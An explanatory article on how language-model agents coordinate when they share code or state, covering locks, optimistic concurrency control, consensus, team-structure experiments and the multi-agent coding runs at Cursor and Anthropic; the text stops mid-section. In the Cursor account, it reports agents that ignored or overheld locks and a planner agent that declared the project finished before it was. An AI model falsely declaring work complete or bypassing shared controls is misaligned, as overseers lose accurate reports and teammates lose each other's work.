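# How language-model agents coordinate in distributed systems: synchronisation, consensus and conflict resolution

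## What coordination means when the agents are language models

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools. The text it produces includes commands, such as to read a file, change a database or send a message. The result of each command goes into the agent's context, the private record from which the model produces its next step. Companies and researchers now run several such agents at once on the same code, computing cluster or budget. Coordination is the set of arrangements that make the agents' separate actions fit together. Most of its vocabulary, much of it forty or fifty years old, comes from databases and from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines and communicate over a network.

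In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict between two agents working in the same code repository. Agent A reads `utils.py`, a file of helper functions, and begins to write a new feature in `main.py` that calls one of them, `f_A`. While A is still working, agent B cleans up `utils.py` and renames the function `func_A`. B saves its file, then A saves its own, and the program breaks because `main.py` calls `f_A`, which no longer exists. Neither agent made a mistake in its own task. Working in sequence could have prevented the failure, since A would have read the new name if B had gone first, and B could have updated A's call if A had gone first.

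Shared state is anything that several agents can read or change. In this example it is the files, and in other systems it could be a database, a cluster or a task list. Yang and colleagues distinguish private from shared state by who can change it. Only A can add directly to A's context, so the context is private. Other agents can put messages into A's mailbox, so the mailbox is shared even if only A reads it.

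A *stale read* is a value that an agent still relies on after another agent has changed it. A's knowledge of `f_A` became a stale read when B saved. A *lost update* can occur when two agents edit the same file. Suppose A speeds up one function in `utils.py` while B repairs another. Both start from the same version and write back the whole file, so whichever agent saves last erases the other's work without an error message.

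Git, the version-control program that most software teams use, prevents many lost updates by comparing changes line by line before merging them. It would not have caught the renamed function, because A and B edited different files. Their changes merge cleanly as text but do not work together, which is called a *semantic conflict*. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that code merged this way may not even compile, let alone do what either agent intended.

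Message passing, in which agents send each other information instead of leaving it in shared files, helps because B can tell A about the new name. But messages also go out of date. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that broadcasts a plan, a second agent that sends a correction, and a third that has already started on the original plan when the correction arrives. The third agent checked its mailbox too early, just as A read `utils.py` too early.

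### Synchronisation, consensus and conflict resolution

Synchronisation determines when each agent acts and which version of the shared state it uses. Agents can work in rounds, so that every agent must finish round five before any agent starts round six. This makes it clear what information each agent has received, but every agent must wait for the slowest one. Agents can instead run without waiting for each other and rely on another mechanism to catch conflicts. In both cases, the steps that must happen in sequence limit how much adding agents can speed up the work, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

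Consensus means that all non-faulty agents decide on the same value. The name of the helper function is a trivial case, since either name will do as long as A and B use the same one. Other decisions, such as which of two designs to build, have better and worse answers, and a team can reach consensus on the worse one.

Conflict resolution deals with actions that are already incompatible. Somebody has to discard or redo one of them, or rewrite both until they fit, and the losing agent has to learn what happened. Yang and colleagues raise a practical choice that ordinary databases hardly face. A system that rejects agent A's change can simply tell it to try again, or it can explain that agent B has just changed a particular function in a particular file. With the explanation, A could avoid the contested file, contact B or split the task differently, if the model can use that information.

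These problems overlap. A team might resolve a conflict over a name by holding a vote, which is a way of reaching consensus, or prevent the conflict by making B wait, which is synchronisation. Engineers build their schemes from *coordination primitives*, basic mechanisms such as a lock or a vote. Some schemes have a *central coordinator*, one agent or program that assigns work to the others. In a *self-coordinating team*, the agents divide the work among themselves.

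### The classical tools

A *lock* is an exclusive claim on a task or object that makes others wait or choose something else. If A had locked `utils.py` before reading it and kept the lock until `main.py` was finished, B could not have renamed the function in between. Databases usually distinguish a shared lock, which many readers can hold together, from an exclusive lock for a writer, and two-phase locking is the standard rule for when to take and release both. Locking single functions instead of whole files lets two agents edit unrelated functions in the same file at once, but it requires more bookkeeping.

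Locks often guard against conflicts that would not have happened. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) give the example of two processes that each access one of *n* objects at random and need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions. (A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit.) They propose *optimistic concurrency control*, in which transactions run without locks and the system checks for conflicts before it accepts a change. In the read phase, a transaction reads freely but writes only to private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks whether another transaction has meanwhile written something that this one read. If one has, the transaction starts again; otherwise, its private copies become public in the write phase.

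In the repository, A would finish `main.py` in a private copy, validation would detect that `utils.py` had changed since A read it, and A would redo the work with the new name. Since no agent holds a lock, none can get stuck waiting for one. However, a transaction may fail validation repeatedly, which is called starvation. Kung and Robinson propose restarting that transaction and letting it run to the end while the rest of the database stays closed to other writers, which amounts to a lock on the whole database.

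Both methods aim at *serializability*, the property that a concurrent run ends as if the agents had run one after another in some order. Kung and Robinson treat each transaction as a function that turns one state of the data into another. For two transactions T₁ and T₂ and initial data d, the final data must equal either T₂(T₁(d)) or T₁(T₂(d)). This test avoids the need to examine every possible interleaving. If each transaction on its own keeps the data consistent, so does any sequence of them, and so does any run equivalent to a sequence. Lyu and colleagues also require each read to return the value that the agent would have found at its place in the order.

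In a pair of tasks from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and the x agent goes first, the result is x = 4 and y = 2; in the other order, it is x = 2 and y = 4. If both agents read before either writes, both numbers end at 4, which neither order could have produced, so the run is not serializable. Serializability allows either of the first two results, so if it matters who goes first, someone has to decide that separately.

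*Deadlock* is a standstill in which each agent waits for something another holds. For example, agent A has locked `main.py` and needs `utils.py`, agent B has locked `utils.py` and needs `main.py`, and neither will release its lock. *Livelock* is endless activity without progress, because each agent keeps reacting to the others. The most natural way to repair the halving tasks, notifying each agent whenever the other's number changes, produces livelock. Both numbers are at 4, so both agents halve again and reach 2, then 1, then a half, without end. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an order of precedence between the agents. If one agent ranks ahead of the other and only the lower-ranked one has to react, the corrections stop after a single step.

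A deadlocked team corrupts nothing but also finishes nothing, so a designer needs two separate guarantees. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms *safety* for a property stating that something will not happen and *liveness* for one stating that something must happen. For a group that has to decide, safety means that it never decides anything wrong, and liveness means that it eventually decides something. A mechanism can easily provide one without the other. Agents that never commit to a name for the function, for example, are safe in this sense but useless. Lamport also found that the two kinds of property require quite different methods of proof.

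*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a type of failure that designers often overlooked, in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the paper's example, generals camped around a city must all attack or all retreat, and they can communicate only by messenger. A traitor can send one general a vote to attack and another a vote to retreat. A majority vote then fails to unite the loyal generals, because they are counting different votes. A good procedure must bring all loyal generals to the same plan and prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A *Byzantine agent* is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. An agent can cause the same failure without bad intentions if it muddles its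 notes and tells one colleague that the tests passed and another that they failed.

*Compensation* is a prepared action that undoes an earlier one which has already taken effect. It is needed when an agent can't try out its changes on a private copy. Changes to a live computing cluster, for example, take effect at once, so the system must be able to reverse them later. If an agent has raised the number of running copies of a service from three to ten, the compensation sets it back to three. Lyu and colleagues stress that the preparation has to come first. A tool that deletes a database must save the contents beforehand, because afterwards nothing is left from which to rebuild it. Some actions, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, have no compensation, and a careful system holds these back until no earlier change can invalidate them. Resetting the service to three copies also does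 not correct the plans of a second agent that read "ten" in the meantime.

### How earlier programs shared out their work

Researchers designed ways for programs to cooperate long before language models. In Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), a machine with a task to give away announces to the network what the task is, who may apply, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle machines rank the announcements and bid on those that suit them, and the announcer, called the task's "manager", awards the contract. Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. Processing machines request sensor data from their area, sensors send their position and equipment to the nearest manager, and each manager picks a well-spread set of sensors. A machine can be manager of one contract and contractor in another, so the network has no permanent central coordinator. It also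 has no shared memory. By contrast, the component programs of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s, communicated only through a common database, the blackboard (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*). When one program posted a guess about a word, the new entry triggered another program that looked for phrases containing it. Gelernter's *Generative Communication in Linda* (1985) presented the tuple space, a pool of records with three operations: `out` adds a record, `read` copies one and `in` removes one. If two processes try to remove the same record with `in`, exactly one of them gets it. The process that added the record need not know which process will take it, and may have stopped running before that process starts.

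*S-Bus* (2026) compares three widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. LangGraph routes shared state through a graph of workflow steps, AutoGen routes it through messages, and CrewAI keeps it in each agent's own memory. None of the three lets an agent own the right to change a piece of shared state. Conflicts are found afterwards, through the agents' own reports or a later check, if at all.

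### Where language-model agents differ from ordinary processes

The plainest difference is time. A simple tool call takes milliseconds, but the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds or minutes, during which other agents can change the shared state several times. Yang and colleagues show that this hurts both classical methods. A lock held while a model reasons keeps every other agent waiting for minutes, and a failed validation throws away minutes of computation. Kung and Robinson knew that very long read phases would be a problem for their design, because the system can keep a record of only a limited number of recent writes, but they assumed that such transactions would be very rare, whereas with agents they are normal. Which method wastes less time depends on how often the agents collide, so Yang and colleagues do not call either one better. Faster models would ease the problem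 under both methods, since shorter reasoning leaves less time for collisions. If B's save invalidates A's work while A is still running, the system can interrupt A at once, which saves computation but requires a way to stop a model and restore its earlier state, or it can let A finish and then reject the result.

Agents also read far more than they use, without declaring in advance what they will read. A database can often tell from a query which records it will touch, but an agent may search a whole repository or list everything in a cluster to find one line. Lyu and colleagues also observe that a command can affect much more than the objects it names. If everything an agent has seen counts as read, locks cover much of the system and validation fails because of irrelevant changes, such as a new line in a log.

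A language model can, however, judge whether a change matters to its plan, which an ordinary transaction cannot do. Kung and Robinson noted that serializability is the weakest requirement that protects the data when the system has no information about what the data mean, but that other approaches may be more attractive when it does. Lyu and colleagues take one such approach. Their system informs an agent of a possible conflict and lets the agent decide which of its actions need repair, so their proof of correctness has to assume that the agent decides correctly.

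In most systems, an agent's context only grows. An ordinary program can fetch the current value of a variable again with very little computation. An agent that has read `f_A` keeps that line in its context and treats it as a fact at every later step, until it reads the file again or a message corrects it. Systems keep the earlier text unchanged so that the computer can reuse its calculations, but this makes restarts awkward. Resetting the files to an earlier state is easy, but the agent's context still contains what it read and the reasoning it built on that, so a true rollback has to rewind the context too.

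*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) adds two differences in what agents produce. Their output varies between runs, because a model samples its answer to a given input from a probability distribution. When A repeats its work after a conflict, it may choose other helper functions, edit other files and run into a new conflict. The definition of serializability also loosens. Because T₁ is no longer a function with one result, the definition can require only that the outcome be one that some serial order might have produced.

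The other difference is that agents write to each other in prose. Messages in Smith's contract net had fixed slots for the task, the conditions and the deadline, filled in using a simple common language. Messages between language-model agents are usually only close to the expected form, and their meaning can drift as they are passed on. Suppose one agent asks for a change that "keeps the old calls working", a second passes this on as "stay compatible", and a third thinks this refers to the file format. The request has changed, although no single message was plainly wrong. In the Byzantine generals problem, some generals may lie, but "attack" means the same thing to all of them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov find no counterpart to this kind of drift in the classical theories of coordination.

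Researchers disagree about how much machinery all this requires. Some expect better models to notice conflicts and talk them through. Yang and colleagues argue that with enough agents some conflict becomes nearly certain however good the models are, that negotiating in prose takes a lot of computation, and that nobody can audit a habit of coordination that exists only in a model's weights. They are equally sceptical of applying database methods unchanged. They also reject the idea that it is enough for copies of the data to converge eventually, as replicated data types ensure, because the copies may all converge on a program that does not run. Their argument about the number of agents holds only for agents that keep touching the same things, and they limit their thesis to agents that read or change shared state during long stretches of reasoning. Agents with separate inputs run a much lower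 risk, so the need for locks, checks and votes depends heavily on how well the work is divided beforehand.

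## Dividing twenty coding tasks among one to five agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested how much the division of work matters. Teams of one to five agents had to write twenty short Python functions. Either a program assigned every function before the run began, or the agents claimed functions as they went along.

The researchers built three sets of twenty functions: a numerical library, an analysis of sales data, and a library for drawing SVG images (pictures described in text). Each function had its own file, a full description and tests. The researchers varied how much the functions depended on each other. In the numerical library, for example, the variance function calls the one for the mean, which calls the one for sums, so the sum has to come first. In the highly parallel version of each set, only two functions formed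 such a chain and the other eighteen were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten, and the highly serial version had a chain of sixteen.

All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. They worked in rounds. At the start of a round, every agent received a list showing each task's status and owner. Each agent then replied with text that could include commands to claim a task, edit a file, run the tests or mark a task as complete.

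The central coordinator in the preassigned teams was a short piece of code, not an agent. It sorted the tasks by their dependencies and assigned them to the agents in turn, but gave each whole chain of dependent tasks to a single agent. In the highly serial version, one agent therefore wrote at least sixteen of the twenty functions. In the self-coordinating teams, software stopped agents from claiming a task before its predecessors were finished, and a lock prevented two agents from writing to the same file at once.

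### How much five agents can speed up the work

Amdahl's law puts a number on the limit that sequential steps impose. If *p* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of agents, the speedup over a single agent is at most

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose one agent needs an hour for each version of the job. In the highly parallel version (*p* = 0.9), the serial tenth takes six minutes however large the team is. Five agents can cut the other 54 minutes to just under eleven, so the job takes about 17 minutes and the speedup is 3.6. In the mixed version (*p* = 0.5), five agents can cut the 30 parallel minutes to six, so the job takes 36 minutes and the speedup is 1.7. In the highly serial version (*p* = 0.2), the job still takes about 50 minutes, a speedup of 1.2, and no number of agents could raise that above 1.25.

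These ceilings are a little too low for this experiment because Amdahl's formula assumes that only one agent works during the serial part. Here, one agent could build the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If every function took equally long, five perfectly scheduled agents could finish the mixed version in half the time one agent would need, a speedup of 2 instead of 1.7. For the highly serial version, the difference is tiny.

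With preassigned tasks, the results broadly followed the law. Extra agents generally helped most on highly parallel work, though how much depended on the model. The median speedup across all preassigned runs was 1.36. On highly serial work the mean speedup was 1.13, close to the law's limit, but the teams used 5.83 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent did. Some of these tokens came from agents with nothing to do. In one mixed run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the work, and an idle agent sent messages such as "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!"

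### What self-coordination cost

When the agents claimed tasks for themselves, the median speedup fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Preassigned teams did better with all three models. The comparison makes the self-coordinating teams look better than they were, because the researchers excluded and reran runs that hit the round limit. Only self-coordinating teams needed these retries (60 with GPT-5.2, 26 with Claude and five with Gemini).

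Mieczkowski and colleagues observed three kinds of conflict in these teams. In a *concurrent write*, two agents edit the same file in the same round and one agent's update is lost. The file lock evidently did not prevent this, presumably because it applied only while an agent was writing to the file, not while it was composing its version. In one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the same first task, a function that formats numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

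In a *rewrite*, an agent replaces a file that a teammate wrote in an earlier round. The remaining kind is out-of-order work, in which an agent tries to write a function before the one it depends on exists. The software blocked early claims, but an agent could apparently write the code without claiming the task. One Claude agent sent the same message in thirteen consecutive rounds, saying that it had written the code for tasks 6 to 16 and was still blocked on task 5.

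The median number of failed tests was 19 in self-coordinating teams and 4 in preassigned ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the conflicts, but part of it may come from how the tests were run. Each run covered all twenty functions, including those nobody had written yet, so a team that took longer and tested more often would record more failures even without conflicts.

Communication also added overhead. Five agents form ten pairs, any of which may need to exchange messages, whereas a central coordinator needs only one link to each agent. Self-coordinating teams sent more messages than preassigned ones and had more idle rounds, in which agents communicated without completing anything. Their token use grew with team size, but their speed did not. To compare token use with speed, the researchers subtracted each run's speedup from its token multiplier. The median excess was 1.17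 for self-coordinating teams and 0.02 for preassigned ones.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Self-coordination had one advantage, which was shorter delays from *stragglers* (workers that take much longer than the others and so hold up the whole round). Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how far the slowest agent in each round lagged behind the average, and found a median gap of 2.64 seconds in preassigned teams and 1.42 seconds in self-coordinating ones.

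Their explanation is that agents without fixed assignments can pick up whatever is unfinished, so a fast agent makes up for a slow one. MapReduce, a system for processing data on many machines, similarly gives late tasks to additional machines and accepts whichever result arrives first. A preassigned team cannot do this, and it loses the most time when one agent holds a long chain of tasks that others depend on. Among preassigned teams, the median gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed tasks and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones.

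However, the measure may exaggerate the benefit, because a preassigned agent that has finished its share sends a one-line reply. This lowers the average time and widens the gap even if the slowest agent is no slower. The self-coordinating teams still finished later, so the second or so saved per round did not make up for the conflicts and extra messages.

### When the leader is also an agent

The preassigned teams benefited because the researchers had written out every task and dependency in advance, which rarely happens in real projects. Code then assigned the work in practically no time, with no risk of misunderstanding. The success of preassignment therefore does not show that a leader agent would do as well, or that a fixed plan would work for a project whose tasks emerge along the way.

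A follow-up experiment suggests that teams of equals can instead be faster than teams with a leader. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, gave teams of five agents an unfamiliar dataset to analyse, a signal-processing library to debug and a text-processing library to extend. Teams in which a leader agent assigned work to four workers took 5.9 minutes on average, while teams of five equals took 3.7 and were slightly more accurate (74% against 70%). The equals still overwrote each other's work more often (35 times per run against 23) and used about a tenth more tokens.

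In a third arrangement, closer to the original preassignment, a leader agent drew up a fixed plan at the start. These teams took 6.0 minutes and reached only 58% accuracy. They fell furthest behind the teams of equals at debugging, with 44% against 100%, probably because fixing one bug often reveals another. On the library extension, where all the functions were known in advance, the fixed plan matched the best result of any team.

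The best overall results came from a compromise that Mieczkowski and colleagues call LATTE. The team keeps a shared graph of tasks and their dependencies. Any agent can add tasks it discovers, and idle workers can claim any task whose predecessors are done. The leader approves changes to the graph and can take a task back from a stalled worker, which it did in 36% of runs. LATTE teams took 3.5 minutes, reached 80% accuracy and overwrote each other's work about four times per run. Their lead over the teams of equals in time and accuracy was not statistically significant, but they used about a third as many tokens.

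### Leaders and peers on other kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures over a wider range of tasks. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks and gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget. In the centralised teams, one agent split up the task and combined the results. In the decentralised teams, agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus, rather than claiming files in a repository. The table gives the mean score of a single agent on five of the benchmarks and the relative change with each kind of team.

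| Task | Single agent | Central coordinator | Peers in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 32% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Whether the agents had a leader or worked as peers mattered far less than the task. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

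Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to make the results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The table mostly fits this, though the peers' gain on office tasks is an exception. They call this their most robust finding, but the term for it in their statistical model was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for the small number of benchmarks. It is better to treat the 45% threshold as a rule of thumb, especially since the models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several generations old.

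Teams with a leader did seem to contain errors better than other teams. By their estimate, based on token counts from the run records, mistakes generated 4.4 times as much extra work in centrally coordinated teams as in a single agent, 7.8 times as much among debating peers, and 17.2 times as much when agents worked in isolation and their answers were simply joined together. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

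Other comparisons favour mixtures of the two structures, as LATTE did. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers teams of 4 to 256 agents, a hybrid protocol outperformed a central coordinator by 14% and, in a smaller pilot, a fully decentralised team by 44%. Studies agree less on team size. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little of the budget left to reason well, but this is largely because they held the budget fixed. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), total token use could grow with the team, and token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight.

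These results don't settle whether a team should consist of copies of one model, as every team in the twenty-function experiment did. Copies that see the same list may well choose the same item, which could be why three Gemini agents claimed the same opening task. But similarity can also help, as in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), where copies of one model exchanged their rankings of the available goals once and then usually resolved conflicts over them in compatible ways without another message. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under a central coordinator on the web research task, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of the strong model alone, while mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher.

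### A catalogue of team failures

Speed and accuracy can show that a team failed, but not how. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified fourteen failure modes by closely reading 150 records of team runs. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. System design faults, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3%, and poor checking of results made up 23.5%. These percentages reflect older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and measure how often each kind of failure occurred, not how much damage it did.

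Most of the conflicts in self-coordinating teams belong to the middle category. The experiment also relied on agents to decide when a function was complete, and a run counted as successful once all twenty functions were marked complete, whether or not the tests passed. The reported speedups are therefore based on the time until a team declared itself finished.

The list of failures also depends on the kind of team that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those teams shared a workspace and a coordinating program. Agents that keep separate private information fail in additional ways, and some of the original fourteen failure modes cannot occur among them. Designers would benefit most from knowing in advance which failures a given structure will produce. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov think this is feasible, based on a few forecasting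 cases. In one, each agent in a chain passed on a confident estimate without checking that the agents before it had found any real evidence, which fits the category of poor checking. In another, agents that tried to agree drifted towards the midpoint of the scale, which did not fit any single entry on the list.

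## Claiming tasks with locks in large coding runs

In the twenty-function experiment, the researchers could list every task in advance and have software check every claim. In early 2026, two companies described coding runs that lasted for days or weeks and involved too many tasks to list in advance. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, set out to build a web browser. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a team of agents write a C compiler. Both companies started with locks, which let an agent claim a task by writing the claim where all the other agents can see it. Cursor soon gave up on locks, while Anthropic kept them.

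### One shared file at Cursor

Cursor's engineers thought a fixed plan would be too rigid for a large project, so they gave all agents equal status and let them divide the work. Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task, and wrote its claim and progress into the file. A lock was supposed to keep two agents from taking the same task.

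Twenty agents then got about as much done as two or three would have. Lin's longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three. The agents spent most of their time waiting. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *h* of its work cycle, at most 1/*h* agents can be productive, since only one can hold it at a time. A throughput of two or three agents therefore suggests that each agent held the lock for roughly a third to a half of the time a task would normally take, although adding a line to a list should take seconds.

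Some agents held the lock far too long. Others forgot to release it, crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it. Forgetting to release the lock makes every other agent wait, which is a liveness problem, and writing without it can let two agents claim the same task, which is a safety problem. More detailed prompts didn't help, and the agents rarely used a tool that let them wait explicitly for another agent's work.

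The engineers next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more robust. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing without much progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy, without which no agent took responsibility for the hard problems or for the project as a whole. That is plausible, but Cursor did not test it separately.

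### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. A planner laid out the work, a lead agent called the executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved most of the coordination problems, but each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, as the preassigned teams did in the twenty-function experiment. Planning everything at the start also made it hard to react to new problems.

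The engineers therefore combined the planner and the executor into one agent that ran continuously, and dropped the judge. This agent had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, edit it and merge the results. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished before it was.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further in the same way. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository and reports back to the planner that requested the work, noting any concerns or departures from the instructions. Workers don't communicate with each other, so they no longer have to maintain a shared file.

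For a while, Cursor also had an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged the workers' changes. The engineers hoped it would keep too many workers from trying to merge at once. Instead, hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent, which recreated the bottleneck of the single lock. Changing the integrator's prompt did not help, so the engineers removed the integrator and let the workers merge their own changes.

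The browser run lasted about a week and peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running simultaneously at the peak. Cursor had to tolerate errors to reach this speed. When the engineers required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could halt the system, because many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. The engineers therefore let small errors stand until an agent fixed them, and Lin suggests a clean-up pass before any release. By this account the error rate stayed low and steady, but there are no figures for it.

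Cursor had no control group. Its engineers also rewrote the project's instructions during the work, which may account for part of the improvement. Counts of commits and lines of code do not measure how much the extra agents contributed. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that a developer working with a single agent built a basic browser in three days. It took 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's browser. The two browsers may differ in what they can do, so this is only an informal version of the single-agent baseline that Cursor's account lacks.

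### One lock file per task at Anthropic

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes a simpler system. Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked without a central coordinator. Each had its own copy of the repository in an isolated environment, and they exchanged work through a central copy.

An agent claims a task by creating a text file in a folder called `current_tasks/`. For example, an agent that wants to work on `if` statements creates `parse_if_statement.txt` and sends it to the central copy of the repository. If a second agent then tries to claim the same task, git rejects its change because its copy lacks the latest commits. The second agent has to fetch those commits, which include the first agent's claim, and pick a different task. The file acts as a lock, but agents obtain it through optimistic concurrency control, so none of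 them has to wait to make a claim.

The agent then works on its own copy. When it has finished, it fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, sends the result to the central copy and deletes its lock file. A loop starts a new session in a fresh environment, where the agent relies on notes and progress files in the repository to find out where the project stands. The lock covers only the choice of task, so two agents with different tasks can still edit the same file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

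Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established C compiler, for one part of the startup code on x86 processors, and its assembler and linker were unreliable.

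Claiming tasks also did not prevent duplicate code. Agents often reimplemented functions that already existed in the project, so Carlini put one agent in charge of merging the duplicates. Other agents had their own roles, covering speed, documentation and overall design.

Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to block such changes, whereas Cursor chose to tolerate errors. Strict checks may be more practical in a team of sixteen agents, because one agent's mistake holds up fewer others.

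### Sixteen agents and the same bug

The lock files worked well as long as there was enough separate work. At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could pick a different one. Once almost all the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to compile it.

The Linux kernel was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Locks could not have solved this, because if one agent had claimed the whole kernel, the other fifteen would have had nothing to do.

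Carlini used GCC to split the work again. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, which was known to work. If an agent tests 50 files this way and the kernel runs, those files are fine and the agent can try others. If the kernel fails, the agent gives half of the 50 back to GCC and rebuilds the kernel. When a single file causes the failure, about six such rounds will find it. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Some errors occurred only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

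This method requires a finished program that does the same job as the one being built, which most projects do not have. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes the same difficulty in teams with a manager agent and several engineer agents. Once the manager could no longer divide the repository into separate parts, additional engineers created conflicts faster than useful work. In teams of eight, the overlap between the engineers' first tasks correlated with the share of their work that the manager rejected (r = 0.78).

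### Why locks worked for one team and not the other

Cursor's locks failed with twenty agents, while Anthropic's worked with sixteen. Those teams are too close in size for that to be the reason. The most convincing explanation is that Cursor had one lock for the whole task list, while Anthropic had one for each task. An agent that forgot to release Cursor's lock could hold up the entire team. In Anthropic's setup, an agent that forgets to delete its file from `current_tasks/` blocks only that task, and the others can choose something else. Git also rejected competing claims automatically, whereas Cursor's agents could ignore the lock. These differences are clear from the two descriptions, but neither company tested how much each one mattered.

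Other explanations are conjecture. The models' training data probably included many examples of git, while Cursor's locking tool was new to them. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have been better at following the procedure than the models Cursor used. Cursor saw its agents avoid difficult tasks. Carlini does not report this, possibly because a failing compiler test shows an agent what remains to be done. However, his agents usually chose the most obvious next problem, so they may have avoided difficult ones too.

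Carlini does not say how often agents left lock files behind. Someone could find out, because Anthropic published the project's full commit history, as the software company Modular points out in its review of the compiler.

### Locks without a record of finished work

After an agent releases its lock on a task, the others need to know whether the task is done. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how much this matters in a controlled test with up to 32 agents. The agents were simple scripted programs, not language models, and worked on abstract tasks rather than real code.

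In the first condition, the agents picked tasks freely. In the second, they had to take a lock on a task before working on it and back off if another agent held the lock. In the third, they also checked a shared record and skipped tasks that another agent had already completed. The table gives the averages for 32 agents. A conflicting edit is one that overwrote a value set by another agent.

| Condition | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
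|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone prevented many conflicts but left most of the duplicated work, because once an agent finished a task and released its lock, another would find the task free and do it again. In a separate run that Sarkar designed to provoke more collisions, locks alone made both problems worse. Agents repeated finished work 180 times with locks, compared with 36 times without any coordination, and made 192 conflicting edits, compared with 104.

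The drop to zero isn't strong evidence, because the agents with access to the record were programmed to skip finished tasks. The 64% is more informative, but it probably overstates the problem for language models, which can see in the repository that a function already exists. In Carlini's project, the code and the tests served as a record of finished work. Once a test passed, no agent had a reason to claim that task, which may also help explain why simple lock files were enough. Sarkar's programs also respected every lock, unlike Cursor's agents, and Sarkar leaves the effect of agents that ignore locks to later work.

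### Claims that expire

Software can handle part of the locking. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, offers teams of agents as an experimental feature. According to its documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead agent creates a list of tasks that its teammates can claim. The software locks the relevant file during each claim so that two teammates can't get the same task.

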